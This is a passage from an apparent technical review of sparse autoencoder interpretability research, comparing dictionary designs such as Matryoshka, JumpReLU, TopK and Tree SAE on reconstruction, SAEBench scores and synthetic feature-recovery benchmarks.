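Whether the remaining latents were better depends on how researchers average the scores. A plain average of automated interpretability scores showed no clear pattern. Smith and colleagues argue that a plain average is misleading here, and describe an extreme dictionary to show why. Suppose 2,304 of its 65,536 latents fire on every token and rebuild the activation exactly, and each of the others fires on one particular pair of adjacent words. If the word-pair latents score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.96. They recommend weighting each latent's score s by how often it fires:

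$$\frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The extreme dictionary then scores below 0.001, because at most one of the roughly 2,305 latents active on a token is readable. By this measure, the new penalty usually beat standard JumpReLU. Most designs scored lower as L0 rose, but dictionaries with the new penalty scored higher beyond a certain L0, which the team couldn't explain. Gated dictionaries had the best scores at low L0.

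The team was unsure whether the penalty was an improvement. They hadn't tested the dictionaries on tasks such as steering or probing, and they suspected that the penalty might just split an uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are equally uninterpretable. A reader of their report objected that frequent latents might belong to features with several dimensions, and that L0, unlike the penalty, is connected to description length. The arithmetic supports the second point. Encoding whether a latent fires takes 1 bit per token if it fires half the time, but about 4 bits in total for fifty latents that each fire on 1% of tokens. Minimising description length would therefore favour the frequent latent, which the penalty discourages.

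### Whether frequent latents mean something

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether very frequent latents, those that fire on over 10% of tokens, are artifacts of training or reflect structure in the activations. They took a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the directions of all its very frequent latents from the activations, and trained a new dictionary on the rest. It learned almost no very frequent latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, very frequent latents appeared as before. Longer training didn't reduce their number.

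Most of the latents that fire on over 30% of tokens had a partner pointing almost exactly the other way, as in the toy case above. Sun and colleagues then looked for what the frequent latents do in Gemma-2-2B and found several kinds:

- Position latents follow how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text.
- Entropy latents lie along directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Some of them affect how confident the model is. Removing one pair made the model's predictions more certain.
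- Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that start with the same letter. In layer 25 they make up a fifth of the very frequent latents.
- Context-binding latents, mostly in the middle layers, follow the current topic, and the topic they stand for changes from text to text. The two latents in one pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

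The researchers tested the context-binding latents by steering. For each pair, the model continued a passage while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other, and a language model judged which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. The judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. An automated interpretability test would probably give such a latent a low score, because no single description fits all the texts, but the model may still use it to keep track of what a passage is about.

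Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequent latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. They also note that latents that fire together so often can jointly span the right space even if their individual directions are wrong. The removal experiment can't rule this out, because it shows only that the activations vary along those directions on most tokens, not that the model uses each direction separately. The evidence is therefore too weak to justify either deleting all such latents or trusting each one.

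### Spliced-in loss as a training target

Ordinary training minimises the reconstruction error, while researchers usually judge the result by the spliced-in loss as well. Braun and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the model's output directly, which they called end-to-end training. The extra term is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the dictionary spliced in, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they match. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, a 2025 paper by Adam Karvonen, combines the two targets as

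$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right)$$

where α rescales the KL term to the same size as the reconstruction error. If the error is 2.0 and the divergence 0.01, α is 200. Using the KL term alone makes reconstruction much worse, because many different activations can lead the model to the same predictions.

End-to-end training takes much more compute. Each step runs the language model twice and then backpropagates through it, whereas ordinary training can collect activations once and reuse them for many dictionaries. It also prevents researchers from shuffling tokens from different texts. Karvonen's version uses less compute by training on reconstruction for most of a 500-million-token run and adding the KL term for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the increase in the model's loss from inserting the dictionary by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full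 end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels and did worse at an L0 of 20.

Much of this gain didn't come from different latents. Karvonen also trained a linear correction on the output of a finished, frozen dictionary, which achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The correction doesn't change which tokens each latent fires on, so any score based on where latents fire stays the same. Combining it with fine-tuning brought almost no further improvement, which suggests that both fix the same error. The spliced-in loss can therefore fall substantially while the meaning of the latents hardly changes.

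The full fine-tuning does change the latents, and it moved SAEBench scores in both directions:

| Dictionary | Spliced-in loss | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fine-tuned | Lower | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| TopK, fine-tuned | Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |

TopK dictionaries changed less, and less consistently. Karvonen suggests that ReLU dictionaries changed more because they started with worse reconstruction, or because the L1 penalty had distorted what they learned. The first explanation fits the moderate view that reconstruction matters up to a point, since the dictionaries with the worst reconstruction had the most room to improve on some scores.

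Dictionaries trained end to end from the start give clearer evidence against using the spliced-in loss as a guide to latent quality. They reached about the same loss as the other dictionaries but scored notably lower on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP. Latents that preserve the model's predictions about equally well can therefore differ in how cleanly they separate concepts. Karvonen suspects that training on unshuffled text lowered the scores, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. In a fine-tuning test, however, increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 made little difference. He also suggests that end-to-end latents may be closer to what the model computes, and that the tests may give higher scores for tidy concepts the model doesn't use. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

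### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs were a deliberate attempt to fix absorption at some cost in reconstruction. The version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 latents in a fixed order and five nested levels, which contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder computes all the latents once, and the BatchTopK rule decides which ones fire.
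2. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, and training records the squared error.
3. The decoder adds the next group of latents to that reconstruction, and training records the new error. This continues until all 65,536 latents are included.
4. The loss is the sum of the five errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Latents in the first group affect all five errors, while those in the last group affect only one, so a latent in the first group helps most if it is useful on many tokens.

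The earlier example of animals and birds shows why this discourages absorption. A bird's activation is a + b, the sum of the "animal" and "bird" directions. Suppose the "animal" latent is in the first group and the "bird" latent is in the third. In a faithful dictionary, the first two levels can represent the animal part of a bird and miss only b, so each has an error of 1. In an absorbing dictionary, the "animal" latent doesn't activate on birds, so the first two levels miss a + b and each has an error of 2. The third, fourth and fifth levels reconstruct the bird perfectly either way. Absorption still frees an active latent for something else, but it lowers the summed errors only if that latent reduces them by more than 2. In an ordinary dictionary, any reduction would be enough.

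This protection applies only if the general latent is in an earlier group than the specific one. If both are in the same group, every level that contains one contains the other, and training favors absorption as much as before. Matryoshka training also increases hedging because its first levels are small dictionaries, as an earlier section described.

Matryoshka reconstructed slightly worse than BatchTopK. At an L0 of 40, it explained two percentage points less variance, which made its error about 7% larger. But its absorption was about 90% lower, and it needed one latent on average to represent a first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. It also did considerably better on SCR and TPP, and its automated interpretability scores were similar to BatchTopK's. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka's scores mostly improved or held steady, while those of other designs often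 got worse. Matryoshka took about 50% longer to train.

Matryoshka was consistently a little worse than other designs on explained variance, but at higher L0 its spliced-in loss was about the same. Bussmann and colleagues think this may mean that its latents are closer to what the language model uses. That is possible, but the end-to-end dictionaries also had a good spliced-in loss and did badly on the tests that Matryoshka did well on.

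They also trained variants on 200 million tokens, which make the trade-off easier to see. The table compares each variant with the standard design of five equally weighted levels:

| Variant | Effect on the model's loss | Effect on the latents |
|---|---|---|
| Levels weighted by size | Better, about equal to BatchTopK | Worse absorption and SCR |
| Three levels | Better | Worse absorption and SCR |
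| Ten levels | Much worse | Slightly better absorption, much worse automated interpretability |
| Larger levels can't adjust smaller ones | Worse | Better absorption at low L0, worse probing and SCR |

Within this family of designs, the variants with a better spliced-in loss had latents that scored worse on two measures of quality. But the ten-level version, which gave up even more reconstruction, was much harder to interpret.

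Bussmann and colleagues also tested the designs on small models trained only on chess or Othello, where people can list features in advance, such as which piece stands on which square. Matryoshka did no better than ReLU, Gated, TopK or p-annealing at matching those features or rebuilding the board, and it did worse when L0 was above about 150. They note that the chess model's activations have only 512 entries, so an L0 of 150 is a large share of them, and they give more weight to Gemma because it is closer to the models people want to understand. Still, among their tests on trained language models, only the board games use features that come from the subject itself, and Matryoshka showed no advantage there. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't ensure that the same useful latents reappear in other training runs or at other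 sparsity levels.

### What Gemma Scope 2 adopted

Google DeepMind used JumpReLU in both releases of its public dictionaries, but gave an additional reason for the second. *Gemma Scope* describes the first release, which used JumpReLU because it was a "slight Pareto improvement", meaning that its frontier was slightly higher than other designs'. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced the second release in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In the technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give the same reason for keeping JumpReLU and add that it lets them penalise how often a latent fires.

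They then made three changes that aren't meant to improve the usual frontier. They trained the SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka loss. They replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one that pulls L0 towards a chosen target, and added a separate penalty on frequent latents, strong enough to remove every latent that fires on over 10% of tokens. They also fine-tuned a few of the dictionaries on the model's output, hoping to learn latents that matter for its predictions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helps the SAEs find more useful concepts and fix flaws.

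The evidence behind these choices is uneven. Matryoshka already had strong results on several scores, although McDougall and colleagues still list whether it solves feature splitting as an open question. The penalty on frequent latents was riskier, because Sun and colleagues had already shown that some of these latents carry information the model uses, such as a token's position. After the penalty, that information must be spread over less frequent latents or left in the reconstruction error, and neither L0 nor an average interpretability score would distinguish the two.

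McDougall and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to measure a dictionary's quality reliably. They evaluate theirs with the reconstruction-sparsity frontier, firing rates and an automated interpretability score. For Gemma 3 1B, wider dictionaries and higher L0 improved reconstruction but had little effect on how interpretable the latents were. Frequent latents were still slightly less interpretable than rare ones, even though the most frequent latents were gone.

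### Matching pursuit and Tree SAE

Matryoshka SAEs gave up a little reconstruction for better latents, and two newer designs test whether that tradeoff is necessary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced matching pursuit SAEs, whose encoder picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. An ordinary encoder computes every latent from the original activation at once, so it can activate latents that repeat information another latent already supplies.

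Matching pursuit can make a latent's value depend heavily on which other latents the dictionary contains. The toy dictionary has directions for red (1, 0), triangular (0, 1) and "red triangle" (0.6, 0.8). A red object that isn't triangular gives the activation (3, 0), and matching pursuit picks the red latent at a value of 3. A red triangle that gives (3, 3) best matches the combined direction, so the combined latent fires first, at 4.2. This leaves a remainder of (0.48, −0.36), so the red latent then fires at only 0.48. The two objects are equally red, but for the triangle the red latent captures only the redness that the combined latent missed.

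*Tree SAE* compares matching pursuit with TopK, Matryoshka and a new design on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The dictionaries had 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80, except that the matching pursuit algorithm determined its own L0, up to a maximum. Matching pursuit reconstructed activations best but had the least interpretable latents, and their interpretability scores fell as L0 rose. It also did significantly worse than TopK on absorption and splitting, and its latents overlapped with one another more. *Tree SAE* doesn't establish why, although the toy example suggests one way it could happen.

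The new design, also called Tree SAE, gives most latents a parent. A latent may fire only if its parent fires too:

$$h^*_{\text{child}} = \begin{cases} h_{\text{child}} & \text{if the parent fires} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If "bird" is a child of "animal", the "animal" latent can't turn off on birds without also turning off the "bird" latent, so the "bird" latent can't absorb the "animal" feature. A "bird" latent without a parent still could. Training sums reconstruction errors across levels, as Matryoshka does. It also periodically moves child latents that have stopped firing to parents whose tokens still have large errors.

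The gate alone doesn't make a child a special case of its parent, because a parent that fires weakly on unrelated tokens also lets its child fire there. In one trained dictionary, a latent for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", had a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". In another, a latent with no discernible meaning fired on a fifth of all tokens and satisfied the gating rule for many unrelated latents. Tree SAE therefore also requires the parent's direction to help rebuild the child's concept. A pair counts as genuine if the directions of both latents are among the five that best match a probe for the child. Tree SAE had far more genuine pairs than the other designs. The same paper introduced this measure, which closely matches what the design was built to do, so the results on older scores are more informative.

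Tree SAE reconstructed activations substantially better than TopK and Matryoshka, matched Matryoshka on automated interpretability, and remained competitive on absorption and splitting. Its latents overlapped slightly more than Matryoshka's. However, many of its latents never fire, and some pairs still fail the second condition. The main comparison covers only one layer of one small, old model.

If the result holds on larger models, then the Matryoshka dictionary lost reconstruction because of its particular design. Some trade-off must still exist among perfectly trained dictionaries with the same kind of encoder. A faithful dictionary uses two latents for a bird and an absorbing one uses only one, so ruling out absorption can't improve reconstruction. But dictionaries in practice can fall well short of the best possible reconstruction, and Tree SAE's gate gives its encoder an additional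 condition that an ordinary encoder lacks. The extra layer in O'Neill and colleagues' encoder gave similar flexibility and also improved both reconstruction and interpretability. A better encoder can apparently make up for some of the reconstruction lost by keeping latents faithful.

A better encoder isn't enough by itself. Matching pursuit reconstructed better than Tree SAE but had worse latents, because its training doesn't reward general latents for firing on the specific cases. Both designs beat TopK on the frontier, so a researcher who saw only that plot would know that both were improvements but would rank matching pursuit first, despite its worse latents.

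### How the frontier selects designs

The frontier also influences which designs people build on. Researchers chose the JumpReLU dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope release for their small lead on the frontier, and much later work, including *AxBench* and Kantamneni and colleagues' main probing experiments, used them. Their poor results on some tasks therefore partly reflect a choice made before most of the downstream scores existed. However, the small differences between designs in Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study suggest that another design might not have done much better on those tasks.

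Researchers have documented several cases in which the frontier and the quality of the latents did not improve together. The evidence is strongest for Matryoshka, which scored better on several measures than designs trained on the same data, and weaker for matching pursuit, where the comparison used one small model. It is harder to show that comparing designs on the frontier slowed progress, because there is no record of the designs that researchers dropped or never published for reconstructing slightly worse. Matryoshka is a partial counterexample, since DeepMind adopted it within a year even though it explained slightly less variance. Its designers could support it with SAEBench scores, which researchers didn't have in early 2024.

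*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that newer designs don't consistently do better on most of SAEBench's downstream tasks. It calls for training losses that reward interpretability or usefulness, even if reconstruction at a given sparsity gets slightly worse, and cites the interpretability company Goodfire, which has prioritized steering in its recent dictionaries. Training directly on a downstream score would be open to the same Goodhart problem as training on the frontier. Smith and colleagues recommend starting from a known fault and fixing its cause, which is closer to what Matryoshka's designers did.

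## Whether the frontier ranks dictionaries as other scores do

Most comparisons of SAE designs come from people who built one of the designs and usually test it against a few others. Finding out whether the frontier ranks designs as other scores do requires training many designs under the same conditions and running the same tests on all of them. Karvonen and colleagues did this for SAEBench, and their study is the main evidence on the question.

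### How the comparison worked

SAEBench trained dictionaries of seven designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka) on one middle layer in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. It used three sizes, about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and six target values of L0 at each size. That makes 252 combinations, and the released suite has over 200 dictionaries. Every dictionary was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the scores should come from the design, the size or L0.

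The dictionaries' L0 ranges from about 20 to 1,000, well beyond the usual 20 to 200. Designs trained with a sparsity penalty came close to the L0 targets but did not always match them.

Karvonen and colleagues sort their eight scores into four groups: concept detection (sparse probing and absorption), interpretability (the automated score), reconstruction (loss recovered) and disentanglement, which is whether separate concepts have separate latents (unlearning, SCR, TPP and RAVEL). Their main results cover the largest Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, where the designs differ most.

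### The order of the designs

Below an L0 of 100, the seven designs are clearly apart on the frontier. The table sets that order beside what the researchers report about the other scores:

| Design | Place on the frontier, L0 below 100 | Results on the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1 | Often hard to distinguish from TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing |
| TopK | 2 | As for BatchTopK |
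| JumpReLU | 3 | As for BatchTopK |
| Gated | 4 | Worse than p-annealing on absorption |
| Matryoshka | 5 | Best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing |
| p-annealing | 6 | Better than Gated on absorption, though worse on loss recovered |
| ReLU | 7 | Worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but best on one-latent probing at high L0 |

Matryoshka came fifth on the frontier but led on five of the other seven scores. It led by about 30–40% on absorption and SCR, which is more than the noise in those tests. Its lead on sparse probing was small, and Karvonen and colleagues call it only "near best" on the project's web page. The five scores also overlap, because most of them reward a dictionary for keeping general and specific concepts apart, which nested training is designed to do. Chanin has since found SCR and TPP unreliable, as a later section explains, so the absorption and RAVEL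 results are stronger evidence.

Matryoshka's lead holds mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200, and often disappears above 200. On the frontier, too, most designs reconstruct about equally well at an L0 between 100 and 500, and only p-annealing and ReLU do worse. The choice of design therefore seems to matter most when few latents may fire. But better reconstruction is also weakest as evidence there, because dictionaries mix correlated features at low L0, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found.

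Among the five designs other than ReLU and Matryoshka, large differences on the frontier mostly came with small differences on other scores. This is a problem for researchers who choose between such designs by their frontier curves. BatchTopK did lead the frontier at low L0, but it had no matching lead in interpretability or disentanglement.

### Where the rankings agree

ReLU had the lowest loss recovered, and every other design also beat it on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic's interpretability team, which found that most newer designs performed about equally well and that all of them beat ReLU. A large deficit in reconstruction at a given L0 therefore seems to be a useful warning, which fits the moderate position on the frontier.

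ReLU still had the best one-latent probing scores of any design at 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, and it was comparable to the others on unlearning. The probing scores fall within a narrow range, however, so ranking first on probing means less than ranking first on absorption. A probe on single entries of the activation vector averaged 0.65, and all the designs clearly beat it.

The absorption result for ReLU also changed during the project. In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU dictionaries had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU ones. Karvonen and colleagues presented this as a case in which optimising the frontier had led the field to adopt designs with worse latents. They then improved their ReLU training, and the retrained dictionaries had the most absorption. They think the original ReLU dictionaries had less absorption because a large share of their latents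 never fired. This makes sense, because a dictionary with many dead latents is in effect a smaller one, and smaller dictionaries have less absorption.

The reversal took a striking example away from critics of the frontier. It also means the study ranks particular versions of the seven designs. Another team with a better training recipe for Gated or p-annealing SAEs might get a different order.

### What larger dictionaries do to the scores

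Increasing a dictionary's size improved some scores and worsened others. From 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR at a fixed number of removed latents fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka.

Choosing the size by reconstruction and readability would therefore favor the largest dictionary, but a smaller one is usually better for removing a concept cleanly. Both findings can hold because a large dictionary can split "nurse" into latents for hospital nurses, school nurses and nursing degrees. Each latent is easy to describe, but removing the whole concept requires finding all three.

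SCR could also fall as dictionaries grow simply because removing a fixed number of latents takes out a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Twenty latents are about 0.5% of a dictionary with 4,096 latents but only 0.03% of one with 65,536. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents while removing anywhere from 5 to 500. Most designs still did worse at the larger size. ReLU and Matryoshka improved, but ReLU started from the lowest scores of any design.

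They found a similar pattern in Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents, for three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. As size increased, loss recovered and automated interpretability consistently improved, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. The agreement across models and layers makes this one of the better-supported results in the study.

Some of the decline might come from training the larger dictionaries too little. In the SAEBench suite, dictionaries of every size were trained on the same amount of text, and Karvonen and colleagues note that longer training may be worthwhile for the larger ones. They also explored an evaluation based on description length, which would have taken the size of the dictionary into account, but left it out of the suite.

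### Why L0 confounds the comparisons

Almost every score in the suite changes with L0, and they change in different directions:

- Automated interpretability is often better at low L0.
- Loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP rise with L0, and absorption falls. RAVEL and TPP are best at values above 400, far outside the usual range.
- Sparse probing and SCR are often best at moderate values, and for SCR the best results usually lie between 20 and 200.

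The split between the SCR and TPP results puzzled the researchers, since both tests zero a few latents and measure the effect on a classifier. They suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which would make it harder to remove one concept alone. That could explain the TPP result, but SCR should then show the same pattern, and it doesn't.

These trends can make two scores look related when neither helps to predict the other among dictionaries with the same L0. In the following invented example, two designs are each trained at three values of L0:

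| L0 | Loss recovered, design A | Loss recovered, design B | RAVEL, design A | RAVEL, design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 80 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 160 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Across all six dictionaries, the rank correlation between loss recovered and RAVEL is 0.83, but it comes entirely from L0, which raises both scores. At every L0, design A has the better reconstruction and the worse RAVEL score, so the correlation is not strong support for the frontier. The effect of L0 could also explain much of the high correlation that Zhang and Wang found between these two scores. L0 can also create a negative correlation between scores that it moves in opposite directions, such as loss recovered and automated interpretability.

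Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise anyone with a new design to train several dictionaries of both the new design and the baselines, with L0 between 20 and 200, and compare their curves of score against L0. A design whose whole curve lies higher is better on that score at any L0 in the range, whereas a single higher point may only reflect a different L0. Comparing several points also guards against noise, because chance is unlikely to favour the same design at every L0.

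The researchers' own charts of dictionary size don't fully meet this standard, because each design's scores are averaged over all its dictionaries with an L0 between 40 and 200, and the designs are spread differently within that range. The researchers warn that these charts are for judging the effect of size, not for comparing designs.

*Aligned Training* (2026) follows the SAEBench protocol to compare a new training method with standard training at matched L0. It uses ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries for the same two models and three sizes. The new method had higher explained variance and loss recovered at all three sizes and all four sparsity levels. This kind of comparison can show that a gain on the frontier comes from the training method. Finding out whether the latents improved requires the same matched comparison on the downstream scores.

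### Better probing with worse reconstruction

Whitening provides a test of this kind. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, rescaled the activations before training so that they varied equally in every direction and no two directions were correlated. Researchers routinely did this in older work on sparse coding. Sarawatula and Klindt trained ReLU and TopK dictionaries for SAEBench's two models with and without whitening, and averaged the scores over sizes and sparsity settings:

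| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| One-latent probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening lowered both reconstruction scores and raised the one-latent probing score for both designs. For ReLU, it also raised SCR by about half and TPP more than fourfold. For TopK, the changes in SCR and TPP were not statistically significant.

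The ReLU comparison has the problem described above. Sarawatula and Klindt used the same penalty weights for both versions but applied the penalty to whitened activations in one and ordinary activations in the other. The same weight may produce different L0s, so some of the gain on SCR and TPP could come from a change in L0. In TopK dictionaries, k fixes L0, and only the gain in probing remains. That gain is still good evidence against using the frontier to rank dictionaries, because at the same L0, the dictionaries that explained less variance were clearly better at matching single latents to concepts.

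Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may make the dictionary use some of its capacity on directions that contain only noise. If so, a better version might recover some of the lost reconstruction while keeping the gain in probing.

### The smaller model

Reconstruction results were consistent between Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, but the patterns for SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption differed substantially. For example, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR in Gemma-2-2B did not appear in Pythia-160M.

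Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the small size of Pythia-160M. Their tests depend on the model robustly representing concepts such as spelling, professions and gender, and Pythia-160M probably represents them less well. If the model barely distinguishes a professor from a nurse, no dictionary can separate profession from gender in its activations. They therefore base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, which is closer to the models people use.

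The explanation is plausible, but two models are too few to test it. If it is right, Matryoshka's lead should hold in models larger than Gemma-2-2B. If the lead instead depends on something particular to one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the case against the frontier would be weaker. The researchers say on their web page that the lead is clearest at 65,000 latents and may shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries.

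### Many scores and no total

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on the proxy metrics "do not reliably translate to better practical performance". They recommend reporting the whole suite so that users can look at the scores that matter for their purpose, such as SCR for removing gender from a classifier or automated interpretability for reading through latents.

A single total would depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether to rescale the scores before averaging them. Suppose dictionary A scores 0.84 on automated interpretability and 0.70 on absorption (reported so that higher is better), and dictionary B scores 0.80 and 0.90. A plain average favours B, by 0.85 to 0.77. But if interpretability scores across the suite run only from 0.78 to 0.84, and absorption scores from 0.40 to 0.90, a researcher might first rescale each score so that the worst dictionary gets 0 and the best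 gets 1. The average then favours A, by 0.80 to 0.67.

Zhang and Wang object to adding scores without a stated objective, and their objection applies to this advice. They compare the growing list of scores to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to keep their model of the planets consistent with observations.

Chanin makes a more practical objection, that many of the scores are too noisy to give the field a clear target. A long list of scores also makes it easy for a new design to win on at least one by chance. If two designs were equally good and the winner on each of eight scores were random, the new design would win at least one 255 times out of 256, and its designers could report that score first. The frontier leaves less room for this because everyone plots the same two quantities.

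These objections apply more to people who build dictionaries than to people who use them. A user with a specific task can ignore most of the suite, but a designer who wants a generally better dictionary has to decide how much absorption to accept for a gain in readability, and SAEBench leaves that decision to the designer. Reporting many scores is still better than reporting the frontier alone, because anyone who ranks dictionaries by the frontier makes the same trade-off without stating it.

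### How much seven designs can show

Agreement between scores also depends on how different the dictionaries are. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries at L0s of 50 and 100 and ranked the four by each SAEBench score that had enough signal to use. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44. For four Matryoshka dictionaries that differed only in how many nested levels each training step used, the average fell to 0.08. Even the 0.44 may partly reflect L0, since two of the dictionaries had twice the L0 of the others. Designers usually compare close variants of one design, where a ranking on one score gives almost no information about the ranking on another.

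Karvonen and colleagues don't report a correlation between the frontier and the other scores across designs, and seven designs are too few to estimate one well. Two unrelated rankings of seven items have a rank correlation beyond ±0.79 about one time in twenty by chance. If a score put Matryoshka first and kept the other six designs in their frontier order, its correlation with the frontier would be 0.64, which is below that threshold. A researcher might also take 0.64 as support for the frontier, even though choosing a design by the frontier would mean missing the best one for that score.

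The number of dictionaries doesn't solve this problem, because the roughly 36 for each design are repeated measurements of it at different sizes, in different models and at different values of L0. The study is good evidence that the frontier can misplace a design, as it did with Matryoshka in Gemma-2-2B, but we can't tell from one misplaced design out of seven how often that happens.

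## Whether good scores show that the right features were found

Comparing designs can't show whether any of them found the features that the model represents, since every design could score well and miss them. Some researchers instead train dictionaries on artificial activations built from a known list of features and count how many the dictionaries recover. Others randomize the language model or part of the dictionary and check whether the scores fall, as they should if high scores depend on finding what the model has learned.

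### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four sparse autoencoder designs with the correct settings (3,200 latents and an L0 of 20) and checked which true features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical).

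When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million. Here, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

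Dictionaries with the same size, L0 and explained variance differed about fivefold in how many features they found. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK did better because its fixed number of active latents leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to language models, where TopK behaved like the other designs in their later tests.

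How much this says about explained variance depends on what a useless dictionary would score. Suppose that k latents fire, each with a cosine similarity of r to the activation, and that their directions are otherwise unrelated. At the best common strength, they explain this share of the activation:

$$\frac{k r^2}{1 + (k-1)\, r^2}$$

In 100 dimensions, the 20 best-aligned of 3,200 random directions have an r of about 0.28, so a dictionary that had learned nothing could explain about 63% of the variance. The true directions with an ordinary encoder would explain about 68%, by a similar rough calculation. The true directions overlap so much that only about 7 of the 20 strongest responses to an activation would come from features that are present. The problem is also at the edge of what is solvable according to the theory of compressed sensing, because K log(N/K) is about 101 and the activation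 has 100 entries.

Explained variance therefore could hardly show whether a dictionary was right. The experiment is a good reason not to call 0.67 a strong score unless the chance level is known. It is weaker evidence about real dictionaries, because their chance level is usually much lower.

The recovery percentages also give every feature equal weight. With the uneven frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. All four designs recovered mainly the most common features, so the ones that TopK missed hardly ever occur. Training neglects these rare features because missing them adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error. Their absence matters a great deal to someone looking for a rare behaviour, though it matters little for a general description of a model.

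### Recovery in a more realistic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data that looks more like a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can occur only when its parent does and never with its siblings, much as "dog" implies "animal" and excludes "bird". Some features also tend to occur together, and base frequencies across the features range from 0.05% to 40%.

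The features overlap much less than in the 100-dimensional data, with an average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour of 0.15 rather than roughly 0.36. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They recommend a dictionary of 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect real models to have more features than any dictionary has latents. With an L0 of 25, random directions would explain only about 20% of the variance, so a dictionary cannot score well here without learning from the data.

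They trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs for each:

- Matryoshka recovered features best, as measured by the mean correlation coefficient and F1, although it explained relatively little variance.
- Matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered features poorly.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored about the same as each other on both reconstruction and recovery.

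This pattern held when the researchers changed the strength of the correlations, the frequencies of the features or the depth of the family trees. The order also matches the results on real models in earlier sections, which suggests that those results weren't artifacts of the downstream scores. Chanin uses the same artificial data to check those scores, as a later section explains.

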